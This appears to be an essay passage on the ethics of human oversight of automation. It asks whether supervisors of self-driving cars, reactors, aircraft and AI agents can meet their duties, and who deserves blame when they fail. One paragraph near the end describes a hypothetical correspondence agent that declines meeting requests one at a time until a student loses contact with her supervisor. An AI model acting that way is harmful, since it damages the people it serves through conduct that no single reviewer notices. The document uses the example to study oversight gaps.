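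The conclusion follows only if "can" means the same thing in both premises. The moral premise is most plausible when "can" means having the ability and opportunity on a given occasion, as Vranas uses it. But most measurements support the factual premise only if "can" means succeeding often enough. A lawyer who cites a hit rate of 60 percent has shown that people often fail, which does not remove the duty under Vranas's definition.

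The lawyer could repair the argument either by showing that nobody in the supervisor's position could have succeeded even once, or by adopting a stronger moral premise, that a rule may rely on people only for what they can do reliably. That premise is sensible for rules that protect lives, but the lawyer would have to defend it separately.

### A duty to intervene in a self-driving car

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) applied an argument of this kind to cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They imagined a fully autonomous car that drives at least as safely as the average person and asked whether the law could require its user to watch the road and prevent accidents.

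They accepted such a duty only if it reduced accidents and the user had a real chance of preventing them. They doubted that users would have that chance. In Germany, cars had about one accident involving injury every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and a car fit for sale would have to do better. Someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would therefore wait about a century, on average, for an accident to prevent. The user might also cause accidents by overriding a car that was about to respond correctly.

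Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically can't intervene in time, blaming them is a form of defamation. The state would be declaring that someone caused a death through inattention when that person never had a real chance to prevent it. They draw on the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch, who hold that people have a moral right not to be falsely condemned. Because the objection is that the condemnation would be false, it would apply even if punishing users made the roads safer.

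It is less clear what counts as a real chance of preventing an accident. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin give the example of a duty to intervene that lowers the death rate by 15 percent. Such a duty would be well worth having, but users would still fail to prevent about six in seven fatal accidents. A law could keep the duty because it saves lives, and punish only people who were plainly not trying.

The argument also applies less directly to Level 2 cars, which need help much more often than the hypothetical car in the argument. On Victor and colleagues' test track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object in the lane, so drivers in that situation could evidently often avoid it.

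Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of fully autonomous cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, which does not depend on anyone being able to intervene. They reason that all users impose much the same risk on others. They reject holding the user of a car that crashes personally responsible, because that user did nothing different from the rest and was only unlucky.

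People can also owe an explanation without being to blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this strict moral answerability in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). In their example, an AI agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Even if she set the agent up carefully and could not have foreseen the mistake, the wronged collaborator may demand an explanation from her, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

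The defamation argument does not rule out this kind of responsibility as long as people distinguish demanding an explanation from making an accusation, which they often fail to do after a fatal accident.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

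One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

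Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

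The pilots had about four minutes, and Elish accepts that for much of that time they could, in theory, have recovered easily. Their task was therefore possible, although their training and the aircraft's warnings had prepared them badly for it. "Limited control" can mean almost none or quite a lot, so calling someone a moral crumple zone doesn't show that they had no duty. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside.

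People do not always blame the nearest operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and a newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline. The technicians could have learned of the overdoses only from patients who complained of pain. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. This suggests that the public will excuse an operator who plainly could not have known, at least once someone has established the facts.

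*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian deaths caused by military teams that use AI, points out that an operator in a moral crumple zone may understand the situation but feel unable to affect it, or may not understand it at all. A better display would help only the operator who does not understand the situation, while the one who feels unable to affect it needs the authority to act.

Blaming a company does not require excusing its operator. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. In the Tempe crash, the operator could have fulfilled her duty to watch the road, and Uber could still be fully answerable for how it organised her work. The local police chief said within days that Uber would probably not be at fault, an example of the early rush to blame the operator that Elish describes.

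Survey evidence suggests that this reaction is common. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people each read one of five versions of a story in which a partially automated car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails, and the car crashes. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 55 to 65 points more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They recognised that distraction had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but did not therefore shift any blame to the manufacturer. They also blamed a driver whose mind had wandered to dinner about as much as one who had decided to look for a podcast.

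Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on attention, and more than half of them had never driven a partially automated car. A jury that heard from an expert might judge differently.

### What a measured limit shows about one person

Some people can do a task that the average person can't, so average results don't prove that a particular supervisor would have failed. To prove that, we need either that supervisor's own results or a limit that applies to everyone, such as the time anyone needs to see a signal and move a finger.

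Employers can look for exceptional people, but a single test will mislead them. Suppose 100 applicants take a test with ten failures to catch, and each has a 90 percent chance of catching any given one. About 35 will catch all ten, although they are no better than the rest. If hired, they would still miss about one failure in ten at work.

A rule for all licensed drivers has to suit those who react slowly, so a duty that the average driver can fulfil may still be too demanding. When a court judges one driver after a crash, that driver's own abilities and situation matter more than the average driver's.

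Better training or displays might also move the limit. With a direct reading of the water level, the same operators at Three Mile Island might have made the right decision. A duty is therefore "impossible" or "not reliably achievable" for a person with particular equipment. If the plant could have bought equipment that made a task possible, its operators still had no duty to do the task without it, but the owner may have had a duty to buy it.

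It is uncertain how far training can move these limits. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that training overseers and showing them how confident a system is have both had inconsistent effects. Practice is unlikely to bring the minimum response time much below 0.2 seconds, because participants in the reaction-time study had already practised.

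Some kinds of support improve results by removing the decision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, always including the right one if there was one. Only the people left with a single action chose better than those with all six. They also felt less responsible for an unavoidable crash in the last emergency.

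Those people could have rejected the remaining action, but across the whole experiment participants rejected everything on offer in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The support made the duty to choose correctly easy, but left the person unable to correct the AI system if it made a mistake. A success rate achieved this way is of little use to anyone who wants an overseer's independent judgement.

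### People who could have attended but did not

A prosecutor might say, often correctly, that the driver could have watched the road but didn't, since nobody has to look for a podcast while driving. Murray and Vargas would also blame some people who never decided to stop paying attention. This often matches common sense. In an example from *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, people seem blameworthy for leaving a dog in a hot car even though they were unaware of doing so. The philosopher Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues that people can be directly in control of their own ignorance, so blame does not always depend on an earlier bad decision.

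Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power to affect it, enough knowledge of the situation, and self-control, which includes being in a position to stay attentive. In their example, a person overseeing autonomous vehicles lacks self-control in this sense because the job is so dull that a normal person "cannot help" letting their mind wander.

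It is hard to know when this is true of a real job. Laboratory observers kept watch better when they were given a reward or a score, so some of their decline was preventable. But even the prepared people in the reaction-time study missed some targets, and some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study hit an object they were looking at. The prosecutor's objection therefore holds against a driver who chose to do something else, but it is weak against one who was trying to watch and lapsed no more often than other people do. A court may struggle to tell these drivers apart, because a camera can record where they look but not what they are thinking about.

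### Catching each failure and catching them all

Suppose a supervisor has a 95 percent chance of catching any one failure, and faces 50 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of catching all 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percent. There may be no particular failure that the supervisor was unable to catch, yet a perfect record is unlikely.

| Chance of catching each failure | Chance of catching all of 10 | Chance of catching all of 50 |
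|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

In practice, misses may not be independent, because a tired supervisor is more likely to miss several failures. Suppose the supervisor is rested for half of these runs of 50, with a 99 percent chance of catching each failure, and tired for the other half, with a 91 percent chance. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance of a perfect run rises to about 31 percent, nearly all of it from the rested runs. Anyone applying the simple calculation to a real job should first check whether misses cluster.

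The 8 percent chance of catching all 50 does not cancel the duty to try to catch each one. On Vranas's reading of "can", it might not even cancel the duty to catch them all, since his chess player who usually loses does not have much better chances. If "can" means being able to succeed reliably, there is no duty to catch them all.

A miss is also weak evidence of fault. A supervisor who steadily catches 95 percent of failures will miss two or three in 50 on average, and has a 92 percent chance of missing at least one. Seven or more misses would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so they would be a good reason to look for another cause, such as phone use or a broken screen.

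### Accepting an unworkable post

Someone who knowingly accepts an unworkable post may still be at fault. Suppose a programmer agrees to examine 500 of an AI agent's actions a day, knowing she will have less than a minute for each, and then signs them all off. She cannot examine them properly, so her promise does not create a duty to do so. But she may be to blame for making the promise and for signing, because other people rely on her signature. Murray would trace the fault in such a case to an earlier choice. Baum and colleagues similarly hold that if nobody can properly oversee an AI agent, the person responsible for it should delay using it. How much blame the programmer deserves depends on what she knew and whether she could refuse. Some of Beckers and colleagues' participants blamed the driver for choosing to use the car, but a buyer who has never heard that attention fades has not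 knowingly accepted that risk.

### Seven duties

The table applies the three-way test to seven duties. An asterisk marks a borderline verdict.

| Duty | Limiting measurement | Class | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a harm that is complete within the minimum response time | About 0.2 seconds for one prepared response | Impossible outright | An earlier warning, or a delay before the harm |
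| Catch every failure in a long, uneventful watch | Lapses and a stricter criterion; more misses when failures are rare | Not reliably achievable* | A stated tolerance for misses, with tests showing that supervisors meet it |
| Resume control within a few seconds while disengaged | Mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with a long tail of slower drivers | Not reliably achievable* | A car that deals with the emergency itself |
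| Resume control within ten seconds while disengaged but awake | A small share of drivers take longer | Merely hard* | A crash, instead of a controlled stop, when the driver is late |
| Examine every decision when volume exceeds capacity | Decisions × minutes for each > minutes available | Impossible outright* | More reviewers, fewer decisions or a quicker adequate check |
| Stay awake with eyes on the road | Disengagement grows as drivers get used to the system | Merely hard* | Evidence that rested, motivated drivers still fail |
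| Take breaks, and stop a system at a clear warning | None found for people who have the time and authority | Merely hard | No relief, no authority to stop, or a system that is dangerous to stop |

The clearest example of an impossible duty is stopping a harm that is over in a tenth of a second. Drivers in Germany who have slightly longer, but still no time to deliberate, are unlikely to be prosecuted for how they react to a sudden danger unless their own negligence caused the danger, according to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*. Whether a person can stop a harm that takes half a second depends on preparation. Someone with a finger on the button who is expecting one particular signal could do it, but nobody can stay that ready through hours of watching a reliable system.

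A duty to catch every failure is not reliably achievable, even when a watch contains only one or two, because people tend to do worse when failures are rare. In the camera-surveillance simulation with two threats in two hours, people caught about 55 percent of them, which would make the chance of catching both about 30 percent. Whoever wrote such a rule may have meant only that the supervisor should watch conscientiously and report whatever they notice. That duty is hard but possible, though a supervisor who fulfils it may still miss a failure.

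Whether drivers can resume control within a few seconds depends on what counts as control. Many can touch the wheel or the brake within three seconds, though about 41 percent would be too late in the hypothetical group with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. Steering steadily that soon looks close to impossible, because drivers' steering took at least eight seconds to settle in the experiments. These settling times are group averages, so they cannot rule out a few exceptional drivers.

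When drivers have ten seconds to take over, whether the duty is impossible or only hard depends on what happens if they are late. In the slower of the two invented groups, about 2 percent of drivers would take longer than ten seconds. Under the UN lane-keeping rules, the car would then stop itself, so that rate may be tolerable and the duty only hard. If a late response meant a crash, a 2 percent failure rate would be far too high, and drivers could not perform the duty reliably.

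Examining every decision is impossible when even the quickest adequate check takes longer than the time available. A reviewer who handles 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. The earlier examples assumed that a check takes two minutes, but if a few experts could do one properly in 50 seconds, they could perform the duty for at least a day, though perhaps not for a month. A company should therefore measure how quickly good reviewers can work before it decides whether the duty is possible.

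Adding reviewers does not always catch harm that builds up across many decisions. Baum and colleagues describe a correspondence agent that declines meeting requests one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until a student has lost contact with her supervisor. A reviewer who saw only some of the messages could approve each one without noticing the pattern.

Drivers find it easier to keep their eyes on the road than to keep their minds on it. Drivers of the partially automated Volvo became less attentive as they got used to it. Their ability to look ahead had presumably not changed, so habit is a better explanation than inability. In Chinese news reports of crashes from 2015 to 2025, distraction was a factor in 28.7 percent of crashes involving low-level automation and 9.8 percent of other crashes, according to *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated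 vehicles in China*. Fatigue was a factor in 18.5 percent and 12.1 percent, respectively. These figures do not show that automation made drivers unable to pay attention. Speeding was also more common in the crashes with automation, and inattention probably doesn't explain most of that. Journalists may also be more interested in such a crash when the driver was behaving badly.

Staying awake with eyes forward is hard but possible on an ordinary journey with breaks. It may not be reliably achievable for someone who works alone through the night, week after week, though good evidence on such work is scarce. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that drivers might have to pull over when they are no longer alert, but doubt that this would work. Drivers have more time to notice sleepiness than to notice a hazard, but people are often poor judges of their own decline. If the duty also includes keeping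 one's mind on the road, it is not reliably achievable, and neither is catching every failure.

Taking breaks and stopping a system at a clear warning are the easiest duties to defend, because neither depends on noticing something faint or rare. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect their system. But some warnings are unclear, such as the one on Flight 447 that stopped when the danger got worse, and nobody can switch off an aircraft in flight. Supervisors also need someone to cover their breaks and a manager who will accept an occasional false alarm. Without them, supervisors can still physically leave the screen or press the button, but they might lose their jobs for it.
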